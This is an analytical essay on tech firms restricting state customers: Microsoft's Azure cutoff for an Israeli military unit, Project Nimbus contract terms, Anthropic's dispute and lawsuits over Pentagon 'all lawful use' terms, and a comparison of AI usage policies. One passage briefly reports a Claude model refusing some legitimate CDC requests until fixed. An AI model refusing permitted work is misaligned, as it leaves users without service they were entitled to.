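In its final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, Microsoft promised stricter checks before national security contracts, an anonymous channel for employees' concerns and a review of how it handles security clearances outside the United States. A clearance can oblige an employee to keep a customer's secrets from the employer. South Africa's Official Secrets Act created the same problem for American subsidiaries there. Microsoft did not say whether clearances had kept it from learning anything in this case.

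According to the summary, Microsoft suspended the services and then gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms. A provider that will not read a customer's files can rarely prove misuse, but it can ask the customer for an explanation and withhold the service in the meantime. Microsoft did not disclose the ministry's answer.

### What Microsoft disabled

Smith announced on 25 September that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled" some subscriptions held by one unit of the ministry, including cloud storage and AI services. An Associated Press story on SecurityWeek said the review had found that the unit was using Microsoft's products to help carry out mass surveillance. Microsoft itself said only that evidence supported parts of the reporting and that it was making sure the ministry complied with its terms.

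The ministry still buys software, professional services, Azure storage and AI, including language translation, from Microsoft, and the company still works with Israel on cyber defence. Microsoft enforced its ban on certain uses by cutting off only the part of the ministry it suspected of breaking it. If another unit did the same thing, Microsoft would again have to find out from its own records or from press reports.

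Human Rights Watch (2025) published a joint letter in which human rights groups asked Microsoft to go further and suspend all business that contributed to grave abuses by the Israeli military and other Israeli government bodies.

The cut-off probably came too late to affect the stored calls. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* reported that the archive, stored in the Netherlands, held up to 8,000 terabytes and that the unit had hastily moved it after the August article. Sources told the Guardian that the data was going to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Accounts differ on whether the transfer had happened or was only planned. Neither Amazon nor the military responded to requests for comment.

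Israel Hayom (2025), an Israeli newspaper, reported that Unit 8200 could no longer use Microsoft's large-scale data processing and AI analysis, and that changing provider would take time. Nobody has published a figure for the cost or the delay. The unit might have managed without a foreign cloud, since one source told the reporters that buying its own servers would have been significantly cheaper. But Sariel had argued that the army's servers alone could not hold so much data.

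The Israeli military was already using Amazon. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that the military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud to analyse images of Palestinians with facial recognition, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*. Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition* dates the upload to early 2024, more than a year before Microsoft acted. The upload therefore shows that the military had a second supplier ready, not that Amazon filled the gap Microsoft left.

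### No Azure for Apartheid

No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign by current and former Microsoft employees, protested outside the company's developers' conference in May 2024. JNS, a Jewish news service, reported that the campaign wants Microsoft to end all ties with the Israeli military, which would turn the use ban into a customer ban. In May 2025 the campaign asked Microsoft to publish the company's first investigation. Engadget's *Israel is reportedly storing millions of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers* reported that dozens of employees pledged that July to stop working on Azure contracts linked to the military.

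The campaigners also disrupted company events. An engineer interrupted Nadella's speech at Microsoft's 2025 developers' conference, and others protested during the livestream of the company's fiftieth anniversary. In August 2025 current and former employees and local activists set up an encampment at the headquarters in Redmond, and demonstrators entered Smith's office. By late September Microsoft had fired five employees in connection with the protests, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft moves to block Israeli military from using some Azure cloud*. Polaroid had also fired campaigners, but over their support for a boycott.

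The Guardian's reporting was the immediate cause of the cut-off. The campaign had protested for more than a year without any known change in Microsoft's sales, but the company opened its second review nine days after the Guardian's article and disabled some services within two months of it. Those services matched the article's allegations and fell far short of the campaign's demand. Smith credited the Guardian and did not mention the protesters.

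The campaign probably still contributed. Smith was writing to staff, and began by saying he knew many of them cared about the issue. Pressure from employees had also helped bring about the first review, and Microsoft had already said publicly that it found nothing when the Guardian's evidence appeared. The journalists relied on Microsoft insiders and leaked company documents, though it is not publicly known whether any of those insiders belonged to the campaign.

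Shareholder pressure had less visible effect. In July 2025, sixty investors asked Microsoft to review how it monitored customers who misuse AI, but they held $80 million in shares of a company worth more than $3 trillion. In December, shareholders voted down a proposal that Microsoft assess whether its human rights checks worked.

The campaign called the September decision "significant and unprecedented", but objected that Microsoft had disabled "a small subset of services to only one unit", according to SiliconANGLE (2025). KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) reported that organisers were still asking Microsoft to cut its ties with the Israeli military a year after the encampment.

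### A contract without a right to refuse

In 2021, Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with the Israeli government for an initial seven years. Israel can use it to move the records of ministries, security services and military units onto the companies' clouds. The Intercept (2024) reported that the Defense Ministry and the army are customers, and that a procurement document requires two state-owned arms makers to use Google and Amazon for cloud computing.

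In October 2025 the Guardian and its partners described the terms from leaked Israeli Finance Ministry documents, including a final version of the contract. The Wire, an Indian news site, republished +972 Magazine's account. The Nimbus contract reportedly removes a provider's usual power to suspend a customer that breaks its acceptable-use policy. It does so in three steps:

- The contract ranks above the providers' own terms. An Israeli government memo said the companies had agreed to "subordinate" their terms to it.
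- Israel may use any service as it likes, provided that it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology.
- If a provider restricts the service anyway, even over a breach of its own policy, Israel can sue it for breach of contract and collect heavy financial penalties.

If Google learned that an army unit was storing intercepted calls on Google's servers, its usual terms would let it suspend the unit, because its standard policy forbids customers to violate other people's legal rights. Under the reported Nimbus terms, Google would first have to determine whether the unit had broken Israeli law. If a statute or military order authorised the interception, Google could not suspend the service without breaking the contract. South Africa's pass system would have met the same test, since it was legal under South African law. American AI companies later faced a similar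 demand from their own military, which wanted the right to use their models for any lawful purpose.

Under the clause, a provider could still refuse by paying the penalty, or by declining to extend the contract when the first seven years end in about 2028. But it has to accept the restriction before it knows how the customer will use the service, and refusing later costs more than continuing. The reporting also suggests that competition helped Israel get these terms, since Google and Amazon won the contract over Microsoft partly because they were willing to accept them.

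Under another reported clause, if a foreign court orders the companies to hand over Israel's data and forbids them to disclose the order, they must warn Israel anyway by paying it a sum based on the dialling code of the court's country. The payment would be 1,000 shekels for the United States, whose code is 1, and 3,900 for Italy, whose code is 39. A provider that could not reveal even the country would pay 100,000 shekels. Israeli officials noted that the requirement might conflict with American law.

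Israel wanted such terms because its officials worried that activists would sue the companies in Europe, or that a company would decide that "a certain customer is causing them damage" and stop supplying it. Any government that keeps its records on foreign servers has reason to fear suddenly losing them. An analyst quoted by Fortune in May 2025 compared Microsoft's limits to a tank manufacturer telling a country how it may use its tanks, and called this "a new world". Arms-exporting governments have long imposed such conditions, but private suppliers have rarely done so on their own.

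The fear of suddenly losing service justifies only a narrower clause than the one reported. A contract could promise months of notice and help moving data while still letting the provider stop a forbidden use. The reported terms give an intelligence archive the same protection as a ministry's tax records.

Google said it was "false" to suggest that it had been involved in anything illegal. It said its terms of service and acceptable-use policy governed Nimbus, but would not say which of Israel's demands it had accepted. Its statement may be accurate but misleading, because The Intercept had reported that Google and Israel agreed on an "adjusted" set of policies for the contract. Amazon said it had no process for getting round confidentiality orders, did not discuss customers without their consent, and could not see what they ran on its cloud. Israel's Finance Ministry called the suggestion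 that it makes companies break the law "baseless". It confirmed that both companies had "stringent contractual obligations that safeguard Israel's vital interests", but said the terms were confidential.

### The dispute over the word "apartheid"

Israel and many of its supporters reject the comparison in the campaign's name. Some people who use the word "apartheid" mean that Israeli rule resembles South Africa's. Others mean a crime in international law, which the treaty of the International Criminal Court defines as inhumane acts committed within an institutionalised regime in which one racial group systematically dominates another, and intended to maintain that regime. A state could commit this crime without passbooks or racial registers.

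Human Rights Watch and the Israeli group B'Tselem concluded in 2021, and Amnesty International in 2022, that Israel's treatment of Palestinians amounts to apartheid. They point out that Israeli settlers in the West Bank live under Israeli civil law, while their Palestinian neighbours live under military law, need permits to move and cannot vote for the government that controls their territory. They interpret "racial group" broadly, to include national and ethnic origin.

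The Israeli government calls the apartheid charge false and antisemitic, and the United States rejected Amnesty's finding. Opponents of the charge say Palestinian citizens of Israel vote, sit in parliament and serve as judges, which Black South Africans could not do under apartheid. They describe the conflict as a territorial one between two national movements, and the permits and checkpoints as a response to attacks. Richard Goldstone, a retired South African judge who had led a United Nations inquiry into an earlier Gaza war, argued in 2011 that Israel did not intend to dominate the West Bank permanently, because it had accepted the idea of a Palestinian state.

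In July 2024 the International Court of Justice said in an advisory opinion that Israel's measures in the occupied territories breached a treaty article that bans "racial segregation and apartheid". The court did not say which of the two it had found, and Israel rejected the opinion.

Microsoft could act without settling this argument because its ban on the mass surveillance of civilians applies to every customer, whatever kind of state the customer serves. The company never used the word "apartheid" in explaining its decision.

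In December 2026, the Dutch advocacy group The Rights Forum and the campaign group Eko accused Microsoft of facilitating "the crime of apartheid" by hosting parts of Al Munasseq, an app that Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits to work, get medical care, pray or visit family. Anadolu Agency's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app* reported that their evidence came from a Microsoft whistleblower's records, which Amnesty's Security Lab had reviewed. The groups asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft and take enforcement action. The same day, a coalition of legal groups sent the company a second warning about its remaining Israeli contracts, according to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026).

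## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's "all lawful use" terms

In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, refused to let the US military use Claude for everything the law allows. It insisted on banning Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026) notes that this label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments.

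Polaroid, IBM and Microsoft came under pressure over what foreign governments did, whereas Anthropic limited its own government's use of its technology. Americans elect that government, and their judges can strike down its laws, which South African judges could not do under apartheid. Anthropic did not accuse the United States of being a repressive state, and it wanted to keep its military work. The usual reason for refusing to supply Pretoria was that most of the people it ruled could not vote. That reason does not apply to surveillance of Americans, but it applies better to weapons, since the people they would kill abroad cannot vote in American elections. Anthropic also had more to lose than IBM, for which South Africa was a minor market, because Washington can damage an American company's business at home.

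### The two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work with looser rules than the commercial one. It could analyse foreign intelligence, support offensive cyber operations and help with some intelligence collection. Anthropic's surveillance ban protected only Americans, making it narrower than Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance of civilians.

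Anthropic could not enforce either ban technically. Once it delivered a model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it could not see what users typed, change the model or switch it off. It could rely only on its contract, whereas Microsoft could disable an Israeli unit's cloud storage.

For a long time the Pentagon did not treat the bans as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses", a term that lets a government use a product for anything its law permits. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

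Anthropic objected to the surveillance and weapons uses for different reasons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Pentagon that AI made new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address", an objection only new law could answer. On weapons, Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough when a mistake could kill, an objection better models could remove. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

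### The ultimatum

In a memorandum on 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's contracts for AI services. In its subheading, he promised to replace "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism".

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would treat Claude as a danger to national security. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods it considers essential to national security.

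Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the access the Pentagon wanted. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called its staff "Leftwing nut jobs". About an hour later Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Both men allowed up to six months for the transition.

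Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the talks, sent Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but no deal followed.

### Why two laws gave two outcomes

Hegseth had used two laws, and Congress had assigned challenges under them to different courts. Anthropic therefore had to bring two cases:

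- 9 March: Anthropic sued in federal court in San Francisco, and petitioned the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit.
- 26 March: Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the first designation and the orders of Trump and Hegseth while the case continued.
- 8 April: the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation.
- 27 August: Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims and set the first designation aside.
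- 25 September: the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one.
- 13 October: Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, if necessary with all its judges.

The two laws define a supply-chain risk differently. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news report that quotes the opinion at length, explains how the majority read the newer law.

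| | Section 3252 (2010) | Supply Chain Security Act (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add functions or otherwise subvert a system | Similar acts, and also "manipulate" a product |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes, according to Lin | No, according to the majority |
| Who decided | Lin | The D.C. Circuit |

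Lin held that the 2010 law is about covert acts, and that Anthropic had stated its conditions openly. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, had "no quarrel" with that reading. But under the 2018 law, he wrote, the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains each version of Claude to behave in certain ways, and that training could make a future version refuse a task the Pentagon needs.

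The courts also disagreed about free speech, which the different wording does not explain. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. In the memorandum justifying the designation, Michael had complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because it supported AI regulation.

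The timing partly supports the majority, since Amodei had campaigned on AI safety for years without being penalised. But the government's lawyers had told Lin that the Pentagon feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. If the Pentagon did fear this, accepting the term would not have removed that fear, and the refusal alone cannot explain the designation.

The judges were also reviewing different measures. Lin reviewed the ban across all federal agencies and Hegseth's order against private companies, which the government conceded had no basis in statute. Measures this broad looked like punishment. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which is easier to defend as a purchasing decision.

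The courts also disagreed about procedure. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued, and Lin found no emergency that could excuse this. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon could act first, and that the company was not harmed because it later submitted a response, which Hegseth rejected on 3 June.

Anthropic argued in its October petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided on the petition by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

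### The government's case

Voters elect the president and Congress, and Congress and the courts can restrain the military, but nobody elects the managers of an AI company. If each supplier could add its own rules, the armed forces would have to follow differing private policies that no voter had approved and the companies could rewrite. Amodei accepted part of this argument, writing that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

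A supplier's limits can also cause trouble in an emergency. If a swarm of drones attacks a ship and an AI system could direct the defence, the crew has only seconds to respond and cannot stop to ask whether using the system counts as autonomous warfare under a contract. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Mistrust also grew during the talks because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Michael wrote that this raised concerns that the company might disable its software. Media reports in the court record linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026.

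Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Katsas's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. There was a small precedent in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

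Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a group aligned with the Trump administration, argued that a supplier creates a risk even without sabotage. He complained in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty when a vendor of critical software "reserves control over lawful military uses". The Pentagon also had a reason to do more than cancel its own contracts, because contractors had built Claude into products they sold to it. Katsas wrote that Hegseth could choose a "clean break" instead of investigating every such use.

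### The case for Anthropic and the dissent

In reply, Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it could not access a deployed model, and the government stopped defending Michael's claim that the company might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Pentagon staff and cloud companies test each new version before anyone uses it. Amodei had also confirmed, before the designation, that Anthropic had no objection to the operation its executive had asked about.

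The remaining risk is that a future version might behave differently. Katsas was right that training shapes what a model will refuse, and that the Pentagon cannot use one old version indefinitely. But the Pentagon decides when to adopt a new version, and Lin found nothing in the record to show that the Pentagon's tests would miss a problem. Other AI companies also train their models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

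Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the meaning of "manipulate". Because the word appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she read it as covering only deliberate, deceptive acts. In her view, Congress had not meant the law to reach a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government disliked. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

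Henderson's reading fits the rest of the list better. Without it, a company that openly refuses to sell a feature is hard to tell apart from one that hides a fault in its software.

Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, and Lin (2026) stated in the March order that the department did not have to use Claude and could switch to another provider. The dispute is therefore about whether a government that dislikes a supplier's terms may do more than buy elsewhere, a narrower question than whether companies or elected governments should run wars. Anthropic has the better argument, because fear of a private veto justifies ending a contract, and probably removing Claude from contractors' military products, but not telling those contractors to stop using Claude in their unrelated business.

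### Where lawful use falls short

Many of Anthropic's supporters made a procedural argument about government power. Another objection is that the phrase "all lawful use", like the reported Nimbus terms, protects people only as far as the buyer's own law does.

The United States has far stronger safeguards than apartheid South Africa had, but its law still has gaps. American agencies can buy commercial records of people's movements without a warrant. An AI model could combine these records into a profile of each person in the country, a task too large for any team of analysts. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States ratified in 1992, forbids "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy, so surveillance that is legal under American law can still breach the treaty if it is arbitrary. The American government holds that the covenant does not bind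 it outside its territory, but the treaty's monitoring committee rejects this position.

No American statute bans autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the department can rewrite it. The department's own lawyers usually decide what counts as lawful, often in secret.

Defenders of the standard reply that these are reasons to change the law. Human rights treaties are vague and governments dispute their meaning, so a company that applies them is making a political judgement. American courts can also correct abuses, but less easily in secret programmes, because people must first find out what the government is doing. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was monitoring them.

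Anthropic's own bans do not follow human rights law either. The covenant protects foreigners' privacy as well, while Anthropic's surveillance ban covered only Americans.

### What rival companies accepted

Hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic, its rival OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified work. The contract language OpenAI published allowed "all lawful purposes" but barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This restriction adds little, since it forbids only what existing rules already forbid, and it would weaken if the Pentagon relaxed its policy. After criticism, OpenAI added a sentence prohibiting intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

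OpenAI argued that its deal had stronger guardrails than Anthropic's, because it would run the models only in the cloud and keep control of its own safety systems. Amodei called this "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff. OpenAI's arrangement has one advantage over a written ban, since a company that runs the model can notice and stop misuse. On the D.C. Circuit's reading, though, that control would also give the Pentagon better grounds for calling a supplier a risk than it had against Anthropic.

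xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accepted the all-lawful-use standard for classified systems before Anthropic's deadline. Google reportedly agreed in April to "any lawful government purpose". Its contract reportedly described domestic mass surveillance, and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, as uses for which the models were not intended, but gave Google no right to veto lawful operations.

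The standard may spread beyond the military. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, published a draft contract clause that would give the government a licence to use AI systems for any lawful purpose. The clause would also stop suppliers from making a system refuse requests because of their own policies. A tax office or an immigration agency could then use a model in ways the developer forbids to everyone else.

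Some employees of the rival companies disagreed with their employers. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. So did 149 former judges and groups representing the technology industry.

### What the refusal cost Anthropic

The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic. The Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Health and Human Services and other civilian agencies began removing Claude within days. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the designation.

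Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" and its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 per cent. It made these forecasts while seeking an injunction, and Lin blocked most of the restrictions a month after they began. The government cited reports that Anthropic's revenue grew between April and June, but Lin gave this little weight because the injunction was in force at the time. There is no public figure for Anthropic's actual losses, though Reuters reported after the September ruling that the company put the loss of business in the billions.

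In April the D.C. Circuit weighed the loss differently, comparing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

Some officials wanted to keep working with Anthropic. In April the White House discussed cooperation on Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity capabilities. But on 3 September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, according to Curi (2026), *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*.

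### Whether the Pentagon lost any capability

Anthropic's two bans did little to limit the Pentagon. The Pentagon already had Claude on its own systems, Anthropic could not see or stop a forbidden use, and other developers were willing to sell their models without the same limits. There is no public evidence that the bans ever prevented an operation.

The Pentagon lost more through its own response, which ended its use of Claude for permitted tasks such as intelligence analysis. Its chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, a period that ended at the start of September. Hegseth had demanded that the company keep supplying the department during the transition, which suggests that the military could not replace Claude immediately. Contractors also had to rebuild products that relied on it.

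The gap was probably temporary. The substitution argument is stronger for AI models than it was for mainframes, because several companies make comparable models and switching does not require new hardware. Nextgov/FCW reported that GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 and that more models were planned. But no one has published a comparison of how well military units worked before and after the change, and the department has a reason not to publicize a loss.

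Lin cited April news reports indicating that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model. The government did not explain to her why it would use a new model from a supplier it considered a threat.

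## What AI developers' policies say about state customers

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was over two bans in a negotiated contract. A government that buys an AI model on standard terms must instead accept the developer's acceptable-use policy, which the developer can change.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed eight days later. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is older and much shorter. Microsoft has a code of conduct for its AI services, and Meta attached a use policy to its Llama 4 models in April 2025. The Chinese developer DeepSeek releases open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In 2025 it moved its main models to the MIT licence, a standard software licence with no limits on use.

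| Developer | Tracking or monitoring people | Working out people's race or politics | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Only with their consent | Not from biometric data | By contract with certain governments |
| OpenAI | Only with their authorisation | Not allowed | Case by case, for approved partners |
| Google | Only with their consent | No specific rule | If public benefits outweigh the harm |
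| Microsoft | No persistent tracking without consent | Not from biometric data | Facial recognition for approved customers |
| Meta | Only with a legal right to the data | Only with a legal right to the data | Military use by the US and some allies |
| DeepSeek | No rule | No rule | None needed |

### Consent or local law

The policies differ most in how far a government can satisfy them by passing a law. Anthropic forbids customers to "target or track a person" without that person's consent, and applies this to old records as well as live monitoring. A government cannot replace that consent with a law, so the rule would have covered apartheid-era checks on whether a Black worker was allowed to be in Germiston, although South African law authorised them. Meta's rule is weaker because it lets customers collect or infer sensitive information if the law gives them the right to. Google requires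 consent for tracking but only "legally-required consent" for biometric data, so a government could remove the second requirement by changing the law.

In a separate document on national security partnerships, which is part of its current policy, OpenAI refuses to support mass domestic surveillance, including "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring. OpenAI does not specify who must authorise the monitoring, so a government could argue that its own statute is enough. But OpenAI also refuses to help with crimes against humanity, which include apartheid under international law and which no national law can permit.

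Anthropic has the most specific rules on political repression. Customers may not use Claude to find content "to censor on behalf of a government organization", or to suggest whom the police should investigate or arrest. OpenAI has no rule that names censorship, but it forbids customers to interfere with people's exercise of their human rights. OpenAI's partnership principles also rule out retaliation against people for the "lawful exercise of rights", which protects people less in a country that has made protest illegal.

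Some limits apply only in certain countries. In 2024 Microsoft barred US police departments from using the OpenAI models on Azure for facial recognition. For police elsewhere, it barred only real-time recognition on mobile cameras in uncontrolled settings.

Gizmodo, citing the news site Semafor, reported in 2025 that Anthropic's limits on surveillance had also frustrated the FBI, the Secret Service and US Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

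Google, by contrast, has loosened its policy. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, it promised not to build weapons or surveillance tools that violated international norms. Fortune (2025) reported that Google removed this promise from its AI principles in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, and his colleague James Manyika wrote that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on AI that "supports national security". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) called the new wording on human rights "almost meaningless". Customers still may not use Google's AI products to track people without consent, but the removed promise covered what Google itself builds, which would have included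 a surveillance system it designed for a government.

### Exceptions for governments

Anthropic may "tailor use restrictions" for certain governments if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. An earlier version of its exceptions let selected governments use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, but explicitly kept the bans on weapons design, censorship and domestic surveillance. The new clause names no ban that a contract must keep.

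OpenAI requires customers to get its approval before any national security, law enforcement or intelligence use. In its partnership principles, OpenAI says it expects to work with the United States and its allies, but admits that some partners "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". For those partners, it will weigh strategic interests alongside human rights and oversight. OpenAI intends its decisions to build up a body of "case law", but promises to share it only within the company. People monitored by an approved government would therefore have no way to learn what OpenAI had allowed or why.

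Police with a judge's warrant to follow a kidnapper cannot ask for the kidnapper's consent, so a ban without exceptions would stop this work along with the abuse. But companies rarely publish their contracts with governments, so outsiders cannot tell which bans still apply to which government. Polaroid, by contrast, announced in 1971 which customers it would refuse.

### Countries the companies will not serve

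OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not offer their models in China. Chinese companies had been using Claude through foreign subsidiaries, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to Chinese-controlled companies abroad. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars organisations controlled from an unsupported country, including any more than 50 per cent owned by companies from such countries. A software firm in Singapore that is 60 per cent owned by a Beijing company would lose access even if it had never worked for the Chinese state.

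Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force China-controlled companies to share data and cooperate with the intelligence services, whatever their managers want. South African law created the same problem for foreign subsidiaries under apartheid. Anthropic also had a commercial motive, since it worried that Chinese companies would copy its models' abilities and compete with American firms. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reported that the ban could affect hundreds of millions in revenue and that no other major American AI company had publicly adopted one like it.

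Checking who owns a company is easier than checking what it does with a model, but customers can lie about both. RTÉ reported that some people in China reached ChatGPT and Claude through VPNs, which hide a user's location. It also reported that the absence of OpenAI's products had spurred the growth of Chinese models from companies such as Alibaba and Baidu. Even if Anthropic's rule denies the Chinese state Claude, the state may therefore still have a usable model.

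The companies' country lists do not closely follow how repressive a government is. OpenAI and Anthropic have served customers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, both of which Freedom House rates "not free".

In May 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt data centre complex in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati company whose chairman was also the country's national security adviser, would build it, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, with Cisco as another partner. Supporters argued that the project would keep the Gulf states on American rather than Chinese technology. Critics pointed to the Emirates' human rights record, which includes the imprisonment of Ahmed Mansoor, a campaigner whose phone had been a target of government spyware. The project puts valuable computers where the Emirati government could seize them or press their operators for favours, though it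 does not show that OpenAI gave the Emirati police anything.

Anthropic's dealings in the Gulf have been mainly about investment. In July 2025 *Wired* published a leaked memo in which Dario Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek money from the UAE and Qatar. He wrote that the investment would probably enrich "dictators", but that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a hard principle to run a business on. He thought Anthropic needed Gulf money to keep up with rivals, and wanted the investors to have no control over the company. He still objected to building the most advanced data centres in the Gulf, because that would give authoritarian governments power over the AI supply chain.

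Amodei's distinction between money and infrastructure is reasonable, since a small shareholder cannot switch off a data centre. But investors can also gain influence if a company expects to need more of their money, as Amodei acknowledged. Anthropic applies a much stricter test to the owners of its customers than to its own investors. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund took part in its September 2025 funding round, which was announced the same week as the rule on Chinese-controlled companies. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, helped lead another round in February 2026.

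### What a provider can see and switch off

A developer's power to enforce its policy depends on where the model runs.

| Where the model runs | What the developer can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| On the developer's own service (a hosted model) | The account, the requests and the answers, subject to its privacy terms | Single requests or the whole account |
| Resold through a cloud company | Often little, because the cloud company holds the account and the logs | Usually only with the cloud company's help |
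| On the state's own servers | Only what the customer agrees to report | Future versions and support |
| As open weights | Nothing | Nothing in practice |

OpenAI's reports on misuse are the best public evidence of enforcement on hosted models. In February 2025 the company said it had banned accounts, probably in China, that used ChatGPT to debug code and write sales pitches for a tool that monitored social media posts about protests in Western countries. The users claimed to send the tool's findings to Chinese security services. In October 2025 OpenAI described another banned user, apparently linked to the Chinese government, who had asked for help with a proposal for a system to track Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. The system would compare transport bookings with police records to warn of their travel.

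In these cases the users described the surveillance in their own requests. An official who asked only for help matching two lists of names would have been much harder to notice. The bans also may not have stopped the systems. OpenAI found that the social media tool appeared to run on one of Meta's Llama models, which the users could keep on their own machines.

In 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an older version of Meta's Llama model for military intelligence. Meta said this was unauthorised and broke its policy. The licence lets Meta end a user's rights and demand that the user delete the model, but Meta cannot delete the user's files itself.

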